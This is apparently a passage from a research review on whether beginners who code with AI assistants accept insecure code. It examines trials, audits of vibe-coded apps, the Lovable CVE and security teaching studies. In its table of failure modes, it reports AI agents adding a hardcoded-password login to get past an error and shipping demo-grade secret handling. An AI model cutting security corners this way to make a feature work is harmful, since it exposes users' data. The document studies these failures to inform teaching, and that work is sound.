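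These changes in trust seem fairly sensible for judging whether code works. But security was not among the most common reasons students gave for any change, and a project like this would rarely reveal a security flaw. So beginners may learn from experience when an assistant's code is likely to fail visibly, without getting any better at judging its security. The study can't confirm this because it did not compare students' trust with the quality of their code.

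### Does learning with an assistant weaken the ability to check?

Beginners who rely on an assistant may also learn less, which would leave them less able to check its code later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 people who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read, and find errors in, code that used it.

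People who used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Anthropic ran the fellowship programme behind the study, and its summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably gave them useful practice. The assistant did not save significant time on average, although four people without it failed to finish the second task.

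How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
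| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of those without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Using AI may therefore do little harm to learning if people also try to understand the code. But the groups are tiny, nobody was told to use the assistant in a particular way, and people who learn quickly may ask better questions.

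These people were new to the library, but most were experienced programmers who could draw on skills that a beginner doesn't have. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less.

### Repairing a program without AI

A later trial, reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), tested people much closer to the novices discussed here. It recruited 53 undergraduates and 25 people who had graduated from coding bootcamps within the past year. All knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular tool for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an app for students to choose their courses.

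One group of 26 worked without AI, and another 26 could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away, put a bug into everyone's app and gave them 30 minutes to fix it. The bug stopped the app from waiting for the database's reply, so a course appeared to be added but disappeared when the user refreshed the page.

Participants with free access to AI built better apps, which scored 92% on automated tests, compared with 65% for apps built without AI. But only 6 of the 26 participants with free access could later repair a bug, compared with 18 of the 26 who had worked without AI. In a third group, which had to explain the AI's code before using it, 16 of 26 could repair it.

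In the free-access group, the six people who succeeded asked the AI for an explanation about four times each on average, while those who failed asked less than once. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, the explanations may have helped, or people who were already better at programming may have been more likely to ask for them.

The trial's design may explain part of the gap. People without AI had completed less of the app when time ran out, so they probably had less code to search, and they had just written it themselves. Outside the trial, a beginner could also ask an assistant to fix such a bug. The result is still a strong sign that people can build a working program with AI and be unable to repair it alone.

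### Learners who did as well with AI

Longer studies of programming courses don't show a general loss of skill. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies with 1,069 learners. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score with AI − average score without AI) ÷ standard deviation of scores

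The overall estimate was g = 0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). The result depended mainly on whether learners could use AI in the final test. The estimate was 0.76 when they could and −0.06 when they could not (interval −0.36 to 0.24). On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, learners would score about 11 points higher with AI in the test and about one point lower without it, though the data for tests without AI fit anything from five points lower to four points higher.

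A randomised trial at the Technical University of Munich found similar results. Introductory programming students did a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave advice but not solutions, or with no AI. According to *Knowledge Markers* (2026), both AI groups scored better on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but they did not learn more or understand the code better. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, notes that the researchers analysed only 275 of the 452 students they had randomised. Losing so many students could have made the groups less comparable.

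The same survey includes a trial in which people with unrestricted AI tutoring scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI. Restricted access had no clear effect. The survey covers subjects from medicine to economics, so this benefit may not carry over to programming. In a study using logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people with cheap access to AI help improved less than those without AI (1.32 versus 1.95 points on the study's measure), but the evidence for a real difference was weak (one-sided p just under 0.10).

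The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in the ability to find errors, and Sankaranarayanan tested only fixing a bug. A course exam covers many skills, so it could miss a loss in debugging. Students in a course also have weeks to ask questions and practise, while someone in a short trial can let the assistant do everything. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. It argues that data on AI use mostly record people applying skills they already have, so a change in how newcomers learn would be hard to see.

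All these trials measured general skill, in programming or another subject, and none tested whether people could detect security flaws. Detecting flaws involves reading code and finding errors, so losing either skill would probably make them harder to recognise. But the people in Sankaranarayanan's trial knew that their app had a bug and could watch it go wrong, whereas someone whose database lacks an access rule gets no such warning.

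A loss of skill may therefore matter less for people who rarely look for security problems. If the chance that the student in the earlier example recognises a flaw fell from 30% to 20%, they would catch about 4% of flaws instead of about 5%. A professional who looks 80% of the time and fixes 90% of the flaws they recognise would catch 29% instead of 43% if their chance of recognising a flaw fell from 60% to 40%.

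## How many flaws reach software in use?

A flaw that a beginner misses does no harm if a colleague or a scanner catches it, or if nobody ever publishes the program. The number of flawed programs in use is therefore a product of five quantities:

flawed programs in use = programs written × share with a flaw × share the author misses × share that review and scans miss × share published

Each share applies only to the programs that remain after the previous step. Suppose a bootcamp graduate at a company and a person who publishes alone each write 100 programs with the same assistant, and are equally bad at noticing flaws. The figures below are invented except for the 11%, which is roughly the share of vibe-coded web applications that Deng and colleagues found online.

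| | Bootcamp graduate whose code is reviewed | Person publishing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 100 | 100 |
| Share with a flaw | 60% | 60% |
| Share the author misses | 90% | 90% |
| Share that review and scans miss | 30% | 90% |
| Share published | 80% | 11% |
| **Flawed programs in use** | **13** | **5** |
| **Flaw rate among published programs** | **16%** | **49%** |

Lone publishers put fewer flawed programs online than graduates do, because most of their projects are never published. But the apps they do publish are three times as likely to be flawed. The number of programs written can also outweigh the other factors. If lone publishers wrote three times as many programs as graduates, they would have 16 flawed programs in use, compared with the graduates' 13.

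The calculation goes wrong if the beginner and the scanner tend to miss the same flaws. Both are likely to overlook a missing access rule, for example. A scanner that catches half of all flaws may therefore catch far less than half of those the beginner missed. No published study seems to have measured all five quantities for one group of beginners, but researchers can skip the intermediate steps by auditing software that is already online.

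### An audit of 200 published applications

Deng and colleagues looked for vibe-coded applications on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by searching for traces that two AI tools leave behind. Claude Code creates a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable writes its name into the page's metadata. The search found 74,800 repositories, which are project folders with a record of every saved change, or "commit".

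The researchers kept 38,078 repositories that had a written description, at least 500 lines of code and at least ten commits, and that held an application or tool rather than a tutorial. From these, they selected the ones in which AI had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the changed lines of code. This left 9,041 applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between its first and last commits.

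Of these applications, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew 200 of the 984 at random. Two AI agents audited each one, using two different sets of security instructions, so every application received four reports. The 11,150 raw warnings went through three rounds of checking:

1. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.
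2. Another agent traced whether hostile input could reach the weak point and tried a harmless attack on the live site. This left 1,287.
3. Two of the researchers separately read the code and examined the site, and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. This left 1,186.

At least one flaw turned up in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91.0%. A 95% confidence interval for this share, using Wilson's method, is

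[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.91, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 86% to 94%. It accounts only for random variation in which 200 applications the researchers sampled, not for mistakes in the audit.

False alarms would have to be very common to lower the 91% much, because the median flawed application had six reported flaws and all six would have to be false alarms for it to count as sound. Missed flaws would raise the true figure. Two outside security researchers looked for them by auditing 20 of the applications without seeing the results, and found nothing the agents had missed. With a sample that small, up to about 15% of the applications could still contain a flaw that such reviewers would find and the agents would not.

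The researchers rated 219 of the flaws critical (18%), 561 high (47%), 295 medium (25%) and 111 low (9%). Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not, affected 64% of the applications. Injection flaws affected 54%, and faulty login or identity checks affected 51.5%. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information and let an attacker run commands on its server.

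Applications with more than 20,000 lines of code averaged 12.4 flaws, compared with 2.1 for those with 5,000 or fewer. The smaller applications had more flaws per line, so keeping an app small gives a beginner some protection, but the number of flaws doesn't fall in proportion to the app's size.

### How the flaws got into the code

Deng and colleagues also read the code, comments and commit history around each flaw to find its cause. They sorted the causes into eight "failure modes" in three classes. Memory defects arise when the agent loses track of a security task, objective defects come from putting a working feature ahead of security, and knowledge defects arise when the agent or the user does not recognise what security requires.

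| Class | Failure mode | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (160) | Incomplete change propagation | 110 | The agent added a key check for new requests but left 11 older entry points open |
| | Forgotten obligations | 50 | A note in the login code said to add password checking later, and nobody did |
| Objective (274) | Demo-oriented design | 174 | The app kept secret login tokens in the browser, barely disguised, "for demo" |
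| | Function-fix side effects | 100 | To get round a login error, the agent added a second login with a fixed password |
| Knowledge (752) | Hidden security rules | 658 | The app wrote text from outside into a page without making it harmless |
| | User-dependent security | 72 | The agent left the user to keep database backups private, and the user published them |
| | Hallucination | 13 | The code called an encryption function that does not exist |
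| | Insecure instructions | 9 | The project's instructions asked for a secret key to be hidden with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

Hidden security rules, meaning requirements that nobody mentioned, account for 55% of the flaws. This fits with users describing what the app should do and leaving out what strangers must not be able to do. Explicitly insecure requests look rare, but the researchers could see them only if they were saved in the project's files, and most conversations with an agent are not. Some flaws that look like the result of unmentioned rules may therefore have come from insecure requests.

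The 50 forgotten obligations are the most frustrating flaws because the code contained a note that something was missing. Ninety percent were of critical or high severity. Someone who read the login code could have found the note about passwords without knowing anything about security, but in vibe coding, often nobody reads the code.

### Who built these applications?

The audit can't show how many of the flaws came from beginners. Deng and colleagues found that AI wrote almost all of the code, but they didn't identify who had asked for it or how much programming that person knew. Many Claude Code users are professionals. People who keep a project on GitHub with a written description may also know more than the typical owner of a Lovable app, who never needs to look at a repository.

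The researchers found flaws about equally often in the Claude Code and Lovable applications. If Lovable's users are less technical on average, as the company's own figures suggest, experience may have made little difference. But because about nine in ten applications had a flaw, comparing these shares could easily miss an effect of experience. Comparing the number and severity of flaws by the builder's experience would be more informative.

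The study also has no human-written applications for comparison. Deng and colleagues do cite data from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on web security, in which broken access control affected 3.74% of applications. They warn against comparing this directly with their own 64% because the two datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. Four AI audits and a live attack on every application would probably find many flaws in human-written software too. A fair comparison would require auditing small web applications built without AI in the same way.

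The 91% flaw rate covers published applications, whether or not anyone uses them, so it doesn't measure the share of users at risk. Some of the 200 applications may hold thousands of people's records and others only the owner's test account.

### AI-written files in public repositories

Other researchers have scanned single files or changes instead of whole applications. They found much lower flaw rates, partly because a file is a small piece of a program and partly because they relied on static analysis.

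Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 files from GitHub in February 2024 by searching for comments such as "by ChatGPT". They could analyse 7,117 of these, all in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and report that 861 (12.1%) contained at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue. Later writers sometimes apply the 12.1% figure to one language. Surikov, for instance, gives it in a sentence about Python, but the rates for Python were higher, between 16% and 19% depending on the tool.

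The 12.1% also includes many findings that are not security flaws in the sense used here, because the CWE catalogue covers some code quality problems. For example, 57% of the findings in Python files attributed to GitHub Copilot were variables that the program set but never used, which doesn't give an outsider access to data. Including such findings could make the figure too high, but it could also be too low because the scanner could not tell whether an access rule was missing.

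These files may be closer to beginners' work than most. About 61% of the repositories had no "stars", which GitHub users give to projects they like. Schreiber and Tippe also suspect that people who credit ChatGPT in a comment are more often students or inexperienced developers, though nobody checked this with the people themselves.

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python files and 24.2% of JavaScript files. They studied 733 files, nearly all from Copilot, and the most common weaknesses included predictable random numbers, code injection and cross-site scripting. They ran two scanners on each file, which would raise the rate compared with Schreiber and Tippe's single scanner, and removed false alarms by hand, which would lower it. They also left out solutions to programming exercises, which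 have few opportunities for a security flaw. Because the methods differ so much, the gap between 12% and almost 30% is weak evidence that one set of code was worse.

### How does human-written code compare?

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a much better comparison in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They also found AI-written code through comments, then matched each piece with human-written code of similar length from the same project, in the same language and, if possible, the same folder. They used human code written before the project's first visible use of AI to avoid including unmarked AI code.

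The scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. Much of this difference comes from unused code, which caused 45% of the alerts in AI-written code and 51% in human-written code. Without those alerts, the rates would be roughly 5.6 and 6.6. The rates of high-risk alerts, which matter most here, were almost identical (0.514 and 0.520).

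The averages combine languages with opposite results. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts than human-written code in JavaScript, which beginners' web apps use heavily, but fewer in Python. The results also describe AI code that developers had chosen, and often edited, to fit an existing project. Mao and colleagues think this review may explain why the code resembles the human code around it. A vibe coder who accepts everything skips this review, so the study does not show that an unreviewed app is as secure as one written by a person.

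In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned code before and after 302,579 commits by AI tools in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They found that 1.7% of the commits introduced security issues, 22,687 in total. The AI tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

In one example, Copilot committed code that ran a system command with `shell=True`, the same setting that nearly all of Park and colleagues' students left in their programs. A developer later removed it to make the code safer. In a Microsoft project, Copilot built a database query from a user-supplied table name, which allowed SQL injection until a maintainer rewrote the code several weeks later.

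Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still present in the latest version of the project. This may not match the share of security flaws that later review misses, because about nine in ten of the issues were maintenance problems, such as unused variables. Developers may fix security issues sooner because they are dangerous, or later because they are harder to see. Some issues disappeared only because someone deleted or rewrote the code around them. A project with 100 stars also has people watching it, as the graduate's employer does, but the lone publisher does not.

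### One flaw in many Lovable sites

The best-documented case of a flaw that reached users of AI-built apps is CVE-2025-48757. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list of specific known flaws, whereas CWE lists types of weakness. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) dates the discovery to 20 March 2025.

As in the earlier orders example, the browser on these sites queried the database directly with a public key. On many sites, the database's row-level rules were missing or, as Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757*, did not match what the site was supposed to allow. A stranger could then read private records without logging in, and on some sites could also change or add data.

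Palmer told Lovable about the flaw the next day, according to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, an account by the software vendor Superblocks. It reports that more than 170 apps were exposed and that tests retrieved data including email addresses, phone numbers, payment status and secret keys for other services. The flaw entered the public record on 30 May, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers could automate the attack.

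Lovable disputes the record on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. That may settle who is liable, but it leaves the security check to the person least able to do it. Deng and colleagues describe the same mismatch across vibe coding, where the agent makes most of the design decisions but the user, who took little part in them, is responsible for security.

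The repair also has to be made on every affected site. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* lists the commands, which are much like those in the orders example but also withdraw the public's direct access to the tables. An improved app builder can set these rules correctly for new sites, but somebody has to run the commands on the old ones. An owner who thinks the site works has no obvious reason to do that.

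### Tracing recorded flaws back to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's Vibe Security Radar tries to count the published vulnerabilities that AI-written code has caused. According to SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the system starts from a published security advisory, finds the commit that fixed the flaw, and traces the fixed lines back to the commit that introduced them. It then checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, and has a language model judge whether the commit caused the flaw.

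Georgia Tech's article *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical and 25 high-severity. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, gives a slightly later total of 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, covering 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026.

The system could trace a repair for only 24% of the advisories, and many AI tools leave no sign in the code's history, so dividing 78 by 46,831 does not show that AI causes 0.2% of vulnerabilities. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, says the count is a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, a program with more than 300 security advisories that seems to have been largely vibe-coded. The researchers could confirm only about 20 cases there because most of the traces of AI are gone from its history.

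The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. But Liu and colleagues found that commits by AI tools also increased sharply from mid-2025, so the number of flaws could have grown this much even if the flaw rate had stayed the same or fallen. Georgia Tech also notes that Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures. A shift towards tools that leave clear signatures would raise the count even if the code were no less secure.

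The Radar provides even less evidence about beginners. Its cases come from public software important enough for someone to have published both an advisory and a fix. They include wolfSSL, an encryption library, which is not a typical beginner's project.

### Why the 2026 surge is weak evidence

The number of recorded vulnerabilities has also risen sharply. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports 45,207 in the US database between January and 27 July 2026, which is already close to the total for 2025 and on course to roughly double it by the end of the year. In mid-2026, a forecasting team at FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected a smaller total of about 66,000 for the year. That was over 46% above the team's original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

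This surge coincided with the spread of AI-written code, but a record is made when somebody finds a flaw, not when somebody writes it:

flaws recorded in a year = undiscovered flaws in existence × share that people find and report that year

If there were a million undiscovered flaws and people reported 5% of them one year and 10% the next, the number of reports would rise from 50,000 to about 100,000 even if no one introduced new ones. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so a large change in the share reported is plausible.

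The companies' own figures support this explanation. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI discovery for the increase. Both companies sell products with code that is many years old, and new AI-written code alone seems unlikely to have produced so many more flaws in a single year. The FIRST team also attributes part of the rise to changes in how organisations report vulnerabilities.

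An increase in flawed code may still have contributed. To measure how much, researchers would need to count flaws by the date someone wrote them, which the Radar's method allows when the fix is public. Even then, code from 2026 would at first look safer than it is, because people have had less time to find its flaws.

Beginners' apps would barely affect the total either way. The list mostly covers products that many people install or use. CyberScoop reports that the security firm VulnCheck knew of 495 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2026, and that nearly a third were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. A flaw in one shop's booking app would rarely get its own record, and the more than 170 exposed Lovable apps added just one entry to the list.

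## Does teaching change what beginners accept?

Researchers have tried several ways of teaching students to be more careful about insecure code. No published study seems to show that a lesson makes beginners accept fewer security flaws from an AI assistant later, when nobody is reminding them about security. In most studies, students give their opinions after the lesson or search for flaws they have been told to expect.

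### Why the kind of test matters

If a teacher tells a class to find the flaws in a program, everyone looks, so the test measures only how well they recognise and fix flaws. It can therefore favour the wrong lesson. This table extends the earlier invented example of a student who fixes 90% of the flaws they recognise:

| | Look without a reminder | Recognise a flaw when looking | Flaws fixed when told to look | Flaws fixed without a reminder |
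|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 20% | 30% | 27% | 5% |
| After a lesson on recognising flaws | 20% | 60% | 54% | 11% |
| After a lesson on the habit of looking | 80% | 30% | 27% | 22% |

When students are told to look for flaws, the lesson on recognising them doubles their score, while the lesson on looking for them seems useless. In ordinary work, though, the lesson on looking prevents twice as many flaws as the lesson on recognising. Only a test of code that students later write or accept without a reminder to look would show this. A survey of attitudes is even less direct than a test that tells students to look, because they can become more suspicious without catching more flaws.

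### More distrust after a feedback report

Park and colleagues set up an AI assistant to suggest insecure code, and nearly all their students submitted some of it. The researchers then emailed each student a report that marked the flaws in the student's code, explained the cause and revealed the setup. Afterwards, students could answer the earlier question about trust again.

The researchers could match the before and after answers of 21 of the 61 students. Ten (48%) distrusted the security of AI-written code before the task, and 15 (71%) did after the report. Their reasons also became more specific. The number who gave no particular security reason fell from eight to three, and the number who mentioned checking code by hand rose from two to four.

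The change in trust had a p-value of 0.033 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a rise in distrust. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The study had no comparison group, and the students who chose to answer may have taken the report more seriously than those who didn't. They had also just learned that their assistant was rigged, so some of their new distrust may be a reaction to the trick rather than a view of ordinary assistants.

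Even a lasting rise in distrust might prevent very few flaws, since only about one in ten of the distrustful students avoided the insecure encryption. At that rate, five more distrustful students would mean about 0.5 more students avoiding it, on average. Park and colleagues did not test the students' later code.

### Flaws in a student's own project

Textbook examples of security flaws can seem remote from a student's own work. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) tested InjectEd, a system that uses a language model to put a flaw into code a student has already written. The study included 71 students in software engineering and database courses. After the students submitted their final projects, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either a flawed version of their own code or a textbook example of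 the same type of flaw. The teacher had checked the altered projects and chosen the most useful example for each student.

All the students then rated the example on 12 survey questions. The only significant difference was in confusion, which averaged 1.93 out of 5 for students who saw their own code and 2.37 for those who saw the textbook example. Even with no real differences, 12 independent questions would produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time.

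In Frazier and Damevski's table, students with the textbook example gave higher average ratings than the InjectEd group on four of the six learning questions, including how well they understood the flaw (4.40 versus 4.27) and how confident they felt (4.33 versus 4.15). This contradicts their statement that the InjectEd group consistently gave slightly higher ratings for learning. The paper also reports the effect size for confusion as a correlation of 2.53, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The other published figures suggest a value of about 0.35.

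Students' comments were more favourable, and some called the examples eye-opening. But one student concluded that their code was less secure than they had thought, even though InjectEd had added the flaw. A lesson that uses flaws students wrote or accepted themselves would avoid this misunderstanding. The study can't show whether either kind of example helped students find flaws, because it collected only their opinions.

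### Awareness in an introductory course

*Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Virginia Tech added AI security to a computer science problem-solving course. Students learned about privacy and the limits of AI safety measures, built a chatbot and discussed lawsuits over chatbots used by minors. A later class covered secure coding, including the risk that AI tools write insecure code.

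The researchers analysed answers from 244 students, who described the security concerns around language models in their own words at the start and end of the course. By the end, more of them mentioned data leaks, the collection of personal information and malicious use. Some also mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

These are real risks, but they mostly concern what happens to the user's data or how people misuse a model. None of the 17 categories used to sort the answers was specifically about security flaws in AI-written code. A student could therefore become much more aware of AI security in general and still not think to check who can read an app's database. The course had no comparison group, and the survey did not ask students to write or review code.

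### Training for working developers

*Enabling Secure Coding*, by Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, describes a training platform built by researchers at the German engineering company Siemens and two universities. Industry developers tried it in a secure-coding workshop in March 2025. They first marked the flaws they could find in a piece of code without AI, then discussed the code with a chatbot, revised their comments and repaired the code.

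This order makes people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The platform recorded the developers' comments and final code, which could be used to compare how many flaws they found before and after using the chatbot, but the published results cover opinions and conversations instead. Of the 18 developers who answered the survey, 12 agreed that language models improve vulnerability detection.

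Half of the 18 developers chose "trust but verify" as their attitude to language models. Yet most of the submissions that the researchers analysed began with messages such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?" The chatbot had no list of the flaws, so the developers were relying on its judgement to check their own. The developers were volunteers who had just spent two days learning about security, and 11 had more than ten years' experience. Beginners might rely on the chatbot even more, but the study did not include any.

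### Finding flaws when told to look

In *CodeWars*, Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues used exercises to test whether students could find flaws. Fourteen of the students were at the University of Waikato in New Zealand and 18 were at Cardiff University in Wales.

The Waikato students first learned some principles of secure coding and received a list of possible flaws. They then looked for three types of flaw in five code samples, two written by AI and three by people. The types were command injection, buffer overflows (writing past the end of reserved memory) and format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for printing and can expose data in memory. The table shows how many students selected each flaw, with the flaws that were really there in bold:

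| Code sample | Buffer overflow | Format string | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI) | **61%** | **85%** | **38%** |
| 2 (AI) | 53% | **53%** | **70%** |
| 3 (human) | **45%** | 37% | **64%** |
| 4 (human) | **50%** | **35%** | 35% |
| 5 (human) | **60%** | 10% | 10% |

Chaudhary and colleagues report accuracies of 42.5% to 61.5%, but these count only flaws that were present, so a student who selected every possible flaw for every sample would score 100%. On average across the table, students selected a flaw 56% of the time when it was present and 29% of the time when it wasn't, so they could tell the difference to some extent. In the second sample, however, they selected a buffer overflow that wasn't there as often as they selected a real format string flaw.

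The Cardiff students had no list of flaws. They reviewed three login pages, written by a student, an AI model and an expert, and rated each from 1 (no errors) to 5 (many errors). The expert's page was meant to be secure, while the AI's page did not require strong passwords or lock an account after failed attempts. Yet the students rated the expert's page slightly worse on average (2.66 versus 2.43).

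These results show that the task was difficult, even for students who knew to look for flaws. Chaudhary and colleagues say that students improved at identifying vulnerabilities, but they did not test the students before the exercise or compare them with students who had a different lesson, so the results don't show whether CodeWars teaches anything.

### Fixing known flaws with ChatGPT

Teachers could also show students how to use an assistant to repair flaws. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies*, Ferrari, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied 26 people who used ChatGPT for an assignment in a part-time master's course in cybersecurity. The participants had to fix flaws in a web application, working from a classmate's report and a standard list of web security risks.

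The researchers read the conversations and identified 14 ways of using ChatGPT, such as asking for a particular defence, exploring alternatives or having it explain a security measure. They then fitted this equation to the grades, which were out of 100:

expected grade = 61.95 + 3.11 × number of ways used + 3.71 × security expertise

The equation sets expertise to 1 for people who scored high on an earlier security questionnaire and 0 for the others. In the lower-scoring group, the expected grade is about 74 for someone who used ChatGPT in four ways and 84 for someone who used it in seven. The 95% confidence interval for the grade difference per additional way is 0.28 to 5.95 points, so the real difference could be tiny. The equation as a whole had a p-value of 0.067.

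No single way of using ChatGPT was significantly linked to grades after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People who asked ChatGPT for code to implement a named defence scored 26.5 points higher on average than those who didn't, but only three people had not asked for this.

Using ChatGPT in more ways may have helped, perhaps because people compared or improved its suggestions. But someone who spent more time on the assignment would probably both use ChatGPT in more ways and get a better grade. Ferrari and colleagues did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT in a particular way, and they present the result as an idea to test in a controlled study.

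The participants were also far from beginners. Nine had more than ten years' professional experience, and about four in five worked in the technology sector. They also knew that the application had flaws and what kinds to look for. Someone publishing their first app lacks both that experience and that information.

### Writing code again after a security exercise

*Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing later code, but it did not involve an AI coding assistant. The researchers had 56 computer science students write ten C functions for a grocery store's software. The students were not asked to write secure code, and only three had ever taken a security course.

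The students then repaired five flawed functions using a detection tool. One group's tool named the type of flaw and showed where it was. The other group's tool also showed the earlier line that had caused the flaw. Students who saw the cause repaired 86% of the flaws, compared with 57% in the other group (p < 0.01).

Finally, everyone wrote the original ten functions again without a tool. Both groups improved on every function, and those who had seen the causes improved more. The size of their advantage is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 17% and the introduction 9%. Students improved most at checking user input, while mistakes with memory were harder to correct. Islam and colleagues suggest that input checks follow simple patterns that students can quickly learn and reuse.

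This study is better evidence than a survey because students had to write code. But they had written the same functions before, and nobody repeated them without using a tool in between, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also recruited the second group later instead of assigning students at random. Repairing five security flaws gave the students a strong hint about what to watch for. The study can't show whether they would have remembered it weeks later, or noticed the same mistakes in an AI's suggestion.

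### Delayed tests and new exercises

In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students in an introductory programming course to one of four short lessons on using AI to learn. The simplest was a brief reminder, while the most active had students write their own prompts and get automatic feedback. About six weeks later, students could answer a follow-up question on paper, without AI, in their final exam.

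Brief instruction improved how students wrote prompts for learning, but the lessons did not cover security. A paper test also can't show what students do when an assistant offers them a working program. Long-term evidence is scarce in computing education more generally. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of AI tools that adapt to individual computer science students, in which most studies lasted one semester.

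Teachers are developing more practical material. Portland State University ran a course on generative AI in security twice in 2024, according to *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025). SecureCoder, a practice platform for students with some programming experience, has exercises in which they attack or repair a flawed function. In *Creating Exercises with Generative AI for Teaching Introductory Secure Programming* (St. Amour and Tilevich, 2026), three AI models drafted 450 new exercises for the platform.

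Depending on the model, 80% to 92% of the draft exercises on repairing buffer overflows worked correctly. Only 4% to 32% did for command injection, the flaw that almost all of Park and colleagues' students submitted. Teachers would therefore need to check such exercises carefully. St. Amour and Tilevich evaluated the exercises but did not measure what students learned from them.

None of these studies tested a lesson at a coding bootcamp, and Sankaranarayanan's trial with bootcamp graduates did not cover security.

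### A lesson plan worth testing

The following plan is an inference from these studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the evidence for some steps is much stronger than for others.

1. Students use an ordinary AI assistant to build a small web page where customers can see their orders. The instructions don't mention security, so the teacher can see which flaws students accept without a reminder.
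2. In class, students use two test accounts and try to read one customer's orders from the other account. This lets them see a problem that their ordinary tests missed. If the page is secure, the teacher provides a flawed copy.
3. The teacher points out the cause of each flaw, and students repair it and explain the repair without AI. Islam and colleagues' results support showing the cause, and Sankaranarayanan's trial supports asking for explanations.
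4. Students review a mixture of secure and flawed code, writing down their own judgement before they ask an assistant. They lose points for false alarms as well as missed flaws, so they can't do well by rejecting everything.
5. Students practise asking the same question before they publish any app: what could a stranger or another customer read or change? This step is meant to make them look for flaws in the first place, and it has the least direct evidence behind it.
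6. About six weeks later, students build something different with an assistant, again without a reminder. The assistant offers a mixture of secure and flawed code. Afterwards, the teacher explains the test.

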